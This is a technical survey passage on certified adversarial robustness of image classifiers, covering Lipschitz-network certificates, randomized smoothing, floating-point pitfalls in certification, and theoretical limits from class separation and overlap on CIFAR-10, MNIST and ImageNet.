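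GloRo, an earlier method by some of the same researchers as *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, adds an extra class called "not certified". Its score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, within the radius ε. If the predicted class still scores higher, the image is certified. The extra score includes the network's Lipschitz bound, so training also pushes the bound down, and the layers don't have to be orthogonal.

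The extra class reflects only the closest rival, which can change during training. Hu and colleagues found that in the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed between passes for more than 30% of the images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figure was about 10%. Their loss, EMMA, therefore handles all rivals at once. If the target radius is 0.14 and the current lead over one rival certifies 0.10, EMMA raises that rival's score just enough to create a tie, so the loss keeps pushing the two scores apart. Once the certified radius passes 0.14, the added amount stops growing and the push weakens. If the rival is ahead, EMMA adds nothing, and training first works toward the correct label.

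The scale of the scores also matters in a 1-Lipschitz network. It makes little difference in an ordinary network because the weights can grow to compensate, which the Lipschitz constraint prevents. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, studied this scale as a factor τ that multiplies the scores before the loss. They call τ the temperature, although other papers use that word for 1/τ.

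If a two-class 1-Lipschitz network gives one image a score 36/255 on the correct side of zero and another a score 36/255 on the wrong side, then at τ = 1 the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is only 15% larger for the misclassified image. At τ = 10 it is about four times as large, and at τ = 100 more than a million times. Training with a small τ therefore raises the average certificate even if some images are misclassified as a result, while training with a large τ concentrates on correcting mistakes.

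Béthune and colleagues proved that as τ approaches zero, the best network is the one with the highest average certificate, where misclassified images count negatively. Such a network can be wrong almost half the time even if the two classes never overlap. They also proved that as τ grows, the best network approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data. By adjusting the loss, they got a small 1-Lipschitz network to 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but this made it less robust. Training for a larger radius also lowers accuracy. The largest LipNeXt network classified 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

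Cross-entropy also helps explain why ordinary networks have such large Lipschitz constants. The loss never reaches zero, so once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores. Béthune and colleagues proved that if the loss approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit. In one MNIST run, the norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

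### The slope of the score and the shape of the boundary

Huster and colleagues suspected that Lipschitz methods might never perform well because the networks could not represent complicated functions. Liang and Huang made a similar point with the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1. Its slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no 1-Lipschitz function can fit it well.

Béthune and colleagues show that requiring a classifier to be 1-Lipschitz limits the slope of its scores but not the shape of its decision boundary. Any network with Lipschitz constant L becomes 1-Lipschitz if all its scores are divided by L. The scores keep their order, so the new network makes the same prediction for every possible image and has the same accuracy and decision boundary. This rescaling wouldn't help a network fit 1/x, because that task depends on the values themselves and not just their order.

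They tested this in an extreme case by training a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 images with random labels until it reached 99.96% accuracy. A network that can memorise arbitrary labels can have a very intricate decision boundary, but the experiment does not show that the boundary was far from any of the images.

Dividing the score by L does not enlarge the certified radius. The radius equals the true input margin only if the score changes at the maximum rate the Lipschitz constant allows, all the way from the image to the boundary, as the signed distance function does. The value of this function at each point is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. It is 1-Lipschitz because a step of length r can change that distance by at most r. With two classes, the certified radius is the absolute value of the score, so for this function it equals the true input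 margin. From a point with a positive score, a single step of that length against the gradient reaches the boundary.

Two equally robust classifiers with the same Lipschitz bound can certify different radii. Suppose the decision boundary is a circle of radius 2, and let d be the distance from its centre. Inside the circle, the scores 2 − d and 1 − d²/4 are both 1-Lipschitz, and both reach zero at the boundary. At the centre, 2 − d certifies a radius of 2, the true distance to the boundary, while 1 − d²/4 certifies only 1, because it changes slowly near the centre.

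Béthune and colleagues proved that none of the most accurate classifiers has better certificates than the signed distance function of the best possible boundary. For photographs, nobody knows that boundary, so nobody can write the function down. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are networks designed to have a gradient of length 1, so that the score near their own boundary equals the distance to it. Keeping the gradient at the right length everywhere may also require a larger network. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that tight certificates need extra capacity, because the network has to shape the score around the boundary as well as the boundary itself.

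A certified radius can therefore be small because the score rises too slowly between the boundary and the image, or because the boundary is close. The certificate does not distinguish these cases for ordinary networks, though with 1-Lipschitz networks a successful attack often shows which one applies. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 27.8% of the test images before any attack. At a radius of 36/255, the attack found errors for another 8.0%, and only 5.9% were neither certified nor successfully attacked. At least at this radius, loose bounds explain only a small part of what the network failed to certify, and most of it comes from the position of the boundary. Since the Lipschitz constraint does not determine that position, the cause must be the images themselves or how the network learned from them.

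### Certificates and rounding

Rounding errors in the certifier's own calculation can undermine these guarantees. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with only two weights, both tiny. GloRo's published code rounded the network's Lipschitz bound to zero. A constant of zero means the scores never change, so the code certified every input at every radius.

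Rounding in the network's own calculation can also make a certificate false, even if the certifier is exact. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains that a network running in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, since rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. He found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. His search found none at the radii people use in practice, such as 0.141 on CIFAR-10.

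Someone who controls the weights can cause much worse failures. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. But near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are spaced 1/16 apart, so the network loses much of the detail in its scores. Its accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of those issued.

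To account for rounding, Murray separately computes how far it could move the scores anywhere in the ball, and requires a score gap large enough to cover that as well. Most of his networks lost few certificates as a result. LipNeXt may need similar care because it trains in a 16-bit format. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

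## How far certified balls reach on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The best 1-Lipschitz networks now certify about four in five CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but fewer than a quarter of ImageNet images at a radius of 1. Most papers report certified robust accuracy at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). Besides CIFAR-10, they use Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images the same size as CIFAR-10's.

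LipNeXt can be compared with several earlier designs. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) introduced AOL, whose layers become nearly orthogonal during training. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) introduced SLL, a related residual design. LiResNet is a residual network that Hu, Zou and colleagues trained with the EMMA loss. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) improved it by adding large orthogonal layers at the end. BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses orthogonal convolutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Generated" means that the network also trained on images from a diffusion model, a program that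 produces images by removing noise step by step.

| Images | Network | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | SLL | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | LiResNet | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| | BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| | LipNeXt, generated | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
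| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 |
| | BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| | LipNeXt, generated | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| | Improved LiResNet, generated | 48.4 | 37.0 | 26.8 | 18.6 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
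| | BRONet, generated | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| | LipNeXt | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LipNeXt leads most comparisons between networks trained on similar data. Without generated training images, however, AOL certifies more CIFAR-10 images than LipNeXt at 108/255. With them, the improved LiResNet certifies 29.0% of CIFAR-100 images at that radius, slightly more than LipNeXt. More recently, in *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) certified 63.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, ten points below LipNeXt trained without generated images. They mainly aimed for confidence scores that match the network's real accuracy.

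Certified figures also depend on correct code. Hu, Leino and colleagues listed SLL's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 51.3% at a radius of 108/255, while later tables give 47.1%. Araujo and colleagues thank Kai Hu in their acknowledgements for telling them about an issue in their original implementation, and that issue probably explains the difference.

### Accuracy against reach

When LipNeXt is trained with generated images, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 11 to 13 points for each additional 36/255 of radius. AOL starts 21 points lower but loses only about 7.5 points per step. On harder datasets, a smaller share of correct answers can be certified. Without generated images, LipNeXt can certify 51% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10 at 108/255, but only about 40% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. BRONet's share on ImageNet is also about 40%.

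How fast accuracy falls depends on the margin that the loss demands. Prach and Lampert trained a small AOL network on CIFAR-10 with five different settings. Expressed as the radius that the loss aims for, the results were:

| Target radius | Unaltered | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 79.8 | 45.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 1/4 | 77.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 55.0 | 47.9 | 22.2 |
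| 4 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 30.8 |
| 16 | 48.2 | 45.2 | 42.2 | 39.4 | 28.6 |

Raising the target from 1/4 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 7 points and multiplies certified accuracy at radius 1 by nine. Raising it from 4 to 16 makes every figure worse. The highest certified accuracy at radius 1 is 30.8%, from a network that misclassifies 40% of unaltered photographs.

Chiron and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the network's allowed Lipschitz constant L, which has the same effect in the loss as the factor τ that Béthune and colleagues studied. With L = 4, the network had 78.2% ordinary accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy at 36/255. With L = 128, ordinary accuracy rose to 88.6% and certified accuracy fell to 0.8%. When training adjusted L until the network's confidence matched its accuracy, L settled near 35, with 86.6% ordinary accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy.

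The network with L = 128 is probably much more robust than its certificates suggest. AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5, more than three times as large, left it with 32.8% accuracy.

### What scaling bought

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects LipNeXt's accuracy on 400 of the ImageNet classes. They kept the network at 32 blocks and widened it from 64 million to a billion parameters. Certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, by 1.6 to 2.0 points for each doubling of parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Ordinary accuracy rose more, from 40.5% to 51.7%. Extra depth stopped helping at 64 blocks.

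On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, enlarging LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 21.1% to 22.4%. That is 8 points above the 14.2% of the earlier LiResNet, but that LiResNet had only 51 million parameters and classified only 18.8% of unaltered pictures correctly. LipNeXt's lead was smaller at radius 36/255, where BRONet, with 86 million parameters and two million generated pictures, certified 40.7%, half a point less than a LipNeXt 23 times its size. LipNeXt did not use generated pictures on ImageNet, so adding them to its training might improve its results.

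Making a network larger helps little without a good design. An SLL network with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of Tiny-ImageNet images at a radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt network with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%.

On CIFAR-10, a larger network can have lower certified accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0%, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. At still larger sizes, ordinary accuracy kept rising while certified accuracy fell. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less so on new ones. To counter it, they added generated images to the training data. For the 256-million-parameter network, this raised ordinary accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by more at each larger radius (6.0,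 9.2 and 11.6 points).

Hu, Leino and colleagues trained the improved LiResNet on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and measured certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Real photographs alone gave 69.2%, generated pictures alone 75.4%, and three generated pictures for every real one 78.1%. They suggest that generated pictures help because they are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on odd photographs near the boundary. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of quantity, since the generated set had four million pictures, 80 times the number of real ones, according to Lai and colleagues.

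More real photographs would probably help more than generated pictures. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy. Eighty times as many pictures is more than six doublings, yet the best mixture gained only 9 points. Either a generated picture helps much less than a new photograph, or the returns diminish.

### Smoothing with random noise

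There is another way to obtain a known Lipschitz constant, and it works with any network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the majority class. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that class, and p is more than half, then

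certified radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A share of 90% gives a certified radius of 1.28σ, and 99% gives 2.33σ.

A flat decision boundary at distance t from the image shows where the formula comes from. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, so the share of copies on the correct side is Φ(t/σ), and the certified radius is exactly t. If the image moves a distance r towards the boundary, the share becomes Φ((t − r)/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p) falls by r/σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that no base classifier, however irregular its boundary, can make it fall faster.

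Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz argument. Φ⁻¹(p) acts as a score that is zero when the vote is tied, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/σ. Dividing the score by this bound gives the radius, as with any two-class network. This bound depends only on the noise, so the method doesn't require bounding the network's layers.

In practice, the program estimates p from a finite number of votes. Suppose all n noisy copies get the same class. The lowest p consistent with this at 99.9% confidence satisfies pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 votes, that p is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 3.8. So with 100,000 votes, no image can have a certified radius above 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. A million votes raise the limit only to about 4.35σ, and 10,000 votes lower it to 3.2σ.

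This limit appears in published results as a sudden drop in the share of images certified. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports MNIST tests in which the best method at σ = 0.25 certified 96.9% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. Increasing σ moves the drop to a larger radius but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. On ImageNet, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves a picture by 0.5 × 388, or 194, to certify a radius of at most 1.9.

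Even so, smoothing does much better than 1-Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images they tested at a radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised these figures to 71% and 54% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. LipNeXt certifies 22.4% at radius 1. If each doubling of its size kept adding 1.8 points, it would need about 18 more doublings to reach 54%.

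The comparison is uneven because smoothing can use the best classifier available. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which takes the same approach, starts from a pretrained network with 88.6% ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the gap is smaller. At a radius of 0.5, Hu, Leino and colleagues report 65.5% certified accuracy for Carlini and colleagues' method and 52.2% for the improved LiResNet. At a radius of 1, the figures are nearly equal, at 35.5% and 35.1%. Each method used different settings at different radii.

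A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image in one pass, while smoothing needs thousands or tens of thousands. According to Hu, Leino and colleagues, researchers therefore usually test smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation set, or 500 images. A result of 54% on 500 images has a sampling error of about 4 points either way. Each smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, usually up to 0.1%.

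*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for ways to smooth fewer inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports nearly ten times faster certification and much larger radii. At a radius of 3 in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes, it reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best of the earlier methods it compares. However, it calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, which, as with the linearised margin, can be badly wrong. Unless the method also bounds the error, these figures are estimates rather than guarantees.

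### What is lost in ℓ∞

All the image radii so far, apart from that last result, are ℓ2 distances. An ℓ2 radius also gives an ℓ∞ guarantee, but with a much smaller radius. If an image has d values, the corners of an ℓ∞ cube of radius ε lie ε√d from its centre, so the largest such cube that fits in an ℓ2 ball of radius r has ε = r/√d. On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers changes of up to 1.95 grey levels per value, and a radius of 1 covers changes of up to 4.6. Guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 12.2.

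The true ℓ∞ margin may be larger than the figure converted from the ℓ2 radius. For a linear classifier, the ratio of the ℓ2 margin to the ℓ∞ margin is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the length of the weight vector. This ratio reaches √d only if all the weights have the same size. If the classifier uses just k pixel values equally, the ratio is √k. The conversion has to use the worst case, √d, because the ℓ2 radius contains no information about which pixel values the network relies on.

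Smoothing has the same problem. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) credit smoothing's best ℓ∞ results to this conversion from ℓ2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, certifying 8/255 on ImageNet would take noise with σ of at least 12.2/3.8, or about 3.2. This is more than three times the full range of a pixel value, so the noise would obscure most of the image.

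Other kinds of noise can do essentially no better. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every possible base classifier must have a standard deviation of the order of ε√d in nearly every pixel value. Similarly, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that when noise is drawn independently for each value, the largest ℓ∞ radius it can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d.

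The reason is the growth with dimension that Goodfellow and colleagues described. Suppose a base classifier adds up all the pixel values, some with a minus sign, and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who changes each pixel by ε can shift the total by dε, while independent noise typically shifts it by only σ√d. Unless σ is comparable to ε√d, the attack moves almost every noisy copy across the threshold and reverses the vote. Correlated noise with the same variance per pixel does not solve the problem. Its mean squared effect on the total, averaged over all sign patterns, is still dσ², so for at least one pattern the typical shift is no larger than σ√d.

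These results apply to certificates that use only the votes and must hold for any base classifier. A network designed for ℓ∞ can avoid the loss. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) replaces the usual weighted sum in each unit with the largest difference between the unit's inputs and a stored list of values, plus a constant. Moving every input by at most ε changes this output by at most ε, so the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ and its certified radius is half the score gap, whatever the number of pixels.

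L-infinity distance nets are hard to train because only the input that differs most from its weight affects a unit's output, so most weights receive no gradient. The first version certified 35.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022) raised this to 40.1% with a better training procedure. The best adversarially trained networks keep about 74% accuracy under attack at the same radius, but this accuracy is not certified.

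## How far apart natural images of different classes lie

Certified balls around photographs might be small because pictures of different classes lie close together. Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog are a distance D apart. The picture halfway between them is D/2 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label, so no classifier can be right throughout balls of radius D/2 around both. One ball can be larger if the other is smaller, but the radii cannot add up to more than D.

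Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four standard datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes). They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples of different classes lie at least 2r apart. For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image of another class in ℓ∞ distance.

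| Images | Usual ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The last column gives the largest radius that two equal balls around the closest pair can have without overlapping. For CIFAR-10 it is about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. SVHN has the smallest value, 12/255. Most images are much further from other classes than the closest pair are from each other. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of another class is 0.479.

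To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. Two were copies of the same picture, one labelled 1 and the other 5, and the third was very noisy. From Restricted ImageNet, they left out three pictures that each appeared twice, once labelled as a cat and once as a dog, along with two noisy images. The smallest distance depends on a single pair of images, so even one duplicate with conflicting labels would make it zero.

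### Why separated classes allow a robust classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that for any r-separated data there is a classifier that is right on every example and everywhere within a distance r of it. Let d_i(x) be the distance from a picture x to the nearest member of class i, and let the score of class i be

f_i(x) = d_i(x) / r.

Here the classifier picks the class with the smallest score. By the triangle inequality, a step of length t changes each distance d_i by at most t, so it changes each score by at most t/r. Each score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

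An image in class y is at distance zero from its own class, so f_y = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its score is at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r keeps f_y below 1 and every other score above 1, so the classifier still predicts y. At exactly r, two scores can tie. The argument works for any distance metric, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

Huster and colleagues had already given a two-class version in 2018. They also measured how far images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie from the nearest image of another class, and found the distance that 95% of images exceed in each dataset. A certified radius of half that distance would have been far larger than any that existed at the time.

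Networks can also represent such classifiers. Béthune and colleagues proved that if two classes are separated, some 1-Lipschitz network makes no errors on them. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* contains a stronger result for ℓ∞-distance nets, which need only two layers to certify every example of an r-separated dataset at radius r. Each first-layer unit stores one example and outputs the ℓ∞ distance from the input to that example, which is at most 1. The second layer has one unit per class, which stores 10 for each example of its own class and 0 for every other example. It outputs the largest difference between its stored values and the distances, which is 10 minus the distance to the nearest example of its class. The nearest class therefore scores highest. At any example in the dataset, the top two scores differ by at least 2r, and the certified radius in such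 a network is half that gap.

A classifier can be robust even if a given method cannot certify it. Interval bound propagation, for example, tracks a separate range of possible values for each unit. The same paper cites a proof that, for some r-separated datasets of only three points, this method cannot certify all three at radius r, whatever ordinary network is used.

Yang and colleagues also gave the training procedure access to the test set, to check that a standard network design could fit the test images robustly. The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified every test image correctly and kept 99.99% accuracy under attack at 8/255. This is evidence that the design has enough capacity, though the 99.99% was measured against an attack and is not a certified accuracy.

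### New photographs and random labels

The theorem assumes that we know every picture each class can contain. For a finite dataset, its guarantee covers only balls around the images in that dataset, not new photographs. Collecting more photographs can reduce the distance between the closest pair from different classes but never increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy on all possible images, but argue that very close pairs must be rare, since they found none between the test and training sets.

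Yang and colleagues also repeated the measurements after giving every image a random label. The closest CIFAR-10 training pair with different labels was then 0.125 apart, compared with 0.212 for the real labels. They concluded that separation is larger between real classes than within them. But the average distance to the nearest image with a different label hardly changed, at 0.476 with random labels and 0.479 with real ones. In ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 images are far from nearly all other images, whatever their class.

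The theorem also guarantees a perfectly accurate classifier for the randomly labelled training images, robust at a radius of about 16/255 (half of 0.125), which is twice the usual radius. Yet nobody could learn to classify new images from random labels. Separation therefore rules out one obstacle to wide margins, but it is not evidence that a robust classifier can be learned from the available photographs.

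### Errors that no classifier can avoid

One badly labelled pair reduces the smallest distance between classes to zero but causes only one classification error. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) counts the unavoidable errors instead. It considers two classes with k images each, and an attacker who can move any image by up to ε. Two images of different classes are linked if they are at most 2ε apart. The attacker can move both images of a linked pair to the same point, so a classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

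Simply counting the links would overstate the errors. If one cat is close to three horses, there are three links, but a classifier can resolve them all by giving up on the cat. The solution is to pick as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice. If there are m such pairs, at least m of the 2k images must be errors, so the lowest possible error rate is

m / (2k).

A classical theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier achieves this rate, getting no more than m images wrong under attack. Optimal transport, the theory of how to match one distribution with another at the lowest total cost, extends the result from finite sets to whole distributions. The cost of matching two images is 0 if the attacker can make them identical and 1 otherwise. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, also proved that a transport cost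 between two classes determines the lowest possible error under attack.

Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes (cats and horses for CIFAR-10). In ℓ∞, their lower bound on any classifier's error was zero on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of about 0.2, or 51/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the bound was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. According to Yang and colleagues, the bounds in both transport papers are zero at the radii researchers normally use.

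A radius of 0.2 means that the closest cat and horse in the sample were about 0.4 apart, almost twice the 0.212 that Yang and colleagues found across all 45 pairs of classes in 12.5 times as many images. Such limits therefore depend strongly on the sample and on which classes it contains.

The ℓ2 experiments give more direct evidence that distance between classes is not the main obstacle. Adversarial training stopped working beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the radius needed to reduce every possible classifier to guessing is much larger on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values, which makes ℓ2 distances larger, but if the distance between classes limited training, training should still have worked at larger radii on CIFAR-10 than on the other two. Even where training did work, the network's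 error under attack was above the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with the radius, especially on CIFAR-10.

With more than two classes, an attacker may be able to move three or more images to the same point, so checking pairs is not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the method by recording every group of images that can conflict like this. The number of groups grows very fast, but García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, found that leaving out the largest groups changes the result little, which made the calculation feasible for MNIST and CIFAR-10. These bounds are on the number of errors, but networks are usually trained on cross-entropy. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification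 with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the bounds to losses such as cross-entropy.

### A much lower ceiling from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, were far more pessimistic. They calculated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%, so further improvement would be limited to less than 5 points.

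Zhang and Sun started from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier when classes overlap. If the same blurred picture could show either a cat or the back of a dog, even the best classifier will sometimes be wrong. Calculating the overlap requires the probability density of each class throughout pixel space. They estimated it by replacing each known image with a smooth bump and adding up the bumps, which is called kernel density estimation. They then spread the densities out by the attack radius, which increases the overlap, and measured how much probability lay too close to where classes meet.

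Zhang and Sun also replied to the argument from separation that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty about its label is inevitable. In CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by many people, annotators disagreed on more than a third of the images. But Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error without an attack is only 3.1% to 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, so uncertain labels alone explain only a small part of the 32.5% error they consider unavoidable at 2/255.

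Their formula also sets the ceiling on robust accuracy too low. Consider a one-dimensional dataset with one class at −1 and the other at 1, and a radius ε of 0.8. A classifier that checks the sign is correct everywhere within 0.8 of either point, so its robust accuracy is 100%. The formula first spreads the classes over the intervals from −1.8 to −0.2 and from 0.2 to 1.8. It then requires each point in those intervals to be at least 0.8 from the other class's interval. A quarter of the points are closer than that, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75%. It requires the classes to be 3ε apart, when 2ε is enough.

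The actual training images would meet even this stricter condition. At a radius of 2/255, 3ε is 6 grey levels, while the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes are 54 levels apart. The low ceiling must therefore come from the bumps, which fill the space between the classes only if they are wide. The 5,000 training images per class, in a space of 3,072 dimensions, give little evidence about whether narrow or wide bumps are more realistic.

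Results from adversarial training make the ceiling hard to believe. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times the ceiling's radius of 2/255. This does not strictly disprove the ceiling, because accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. But for the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack must have searched out to 8/255 and still missed errors within 2/255 of more than 6% of the test images.

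The transport bounds and the density estimate disagree because the transport calculation leaves the space between known images empty, while the density estimate fills it with hypothetical images. The transport calculation can therefore miss conflicts that more photographs would reveal, and the density estimate can create conflicts between pictures that would never occur.

### How large a ball ought to be

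An attacker can create pictures that would never occur as photographs, and people can often label them. Such a picture may be much closer to the original image than any real photograph of another class is.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for altered MNIST digits that people would label differently from the originals. For each digit, their program found the nearest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit towards it as far as the ℓ∞ radius permitted. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new label.

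| ℓ∞ radius | Success rate of the program | Success rate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For about a fifth of MNIST digits, a ball of radius 0.3 around the image contained a picture that people read as a different digit, even though the closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, which suggests that this radius should be safe. Distances between dataset images can therefore greatly overstate how large a ball should be.

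Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by that amount, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The certificates were valid, but for many of these pictures the prediction should have changed.

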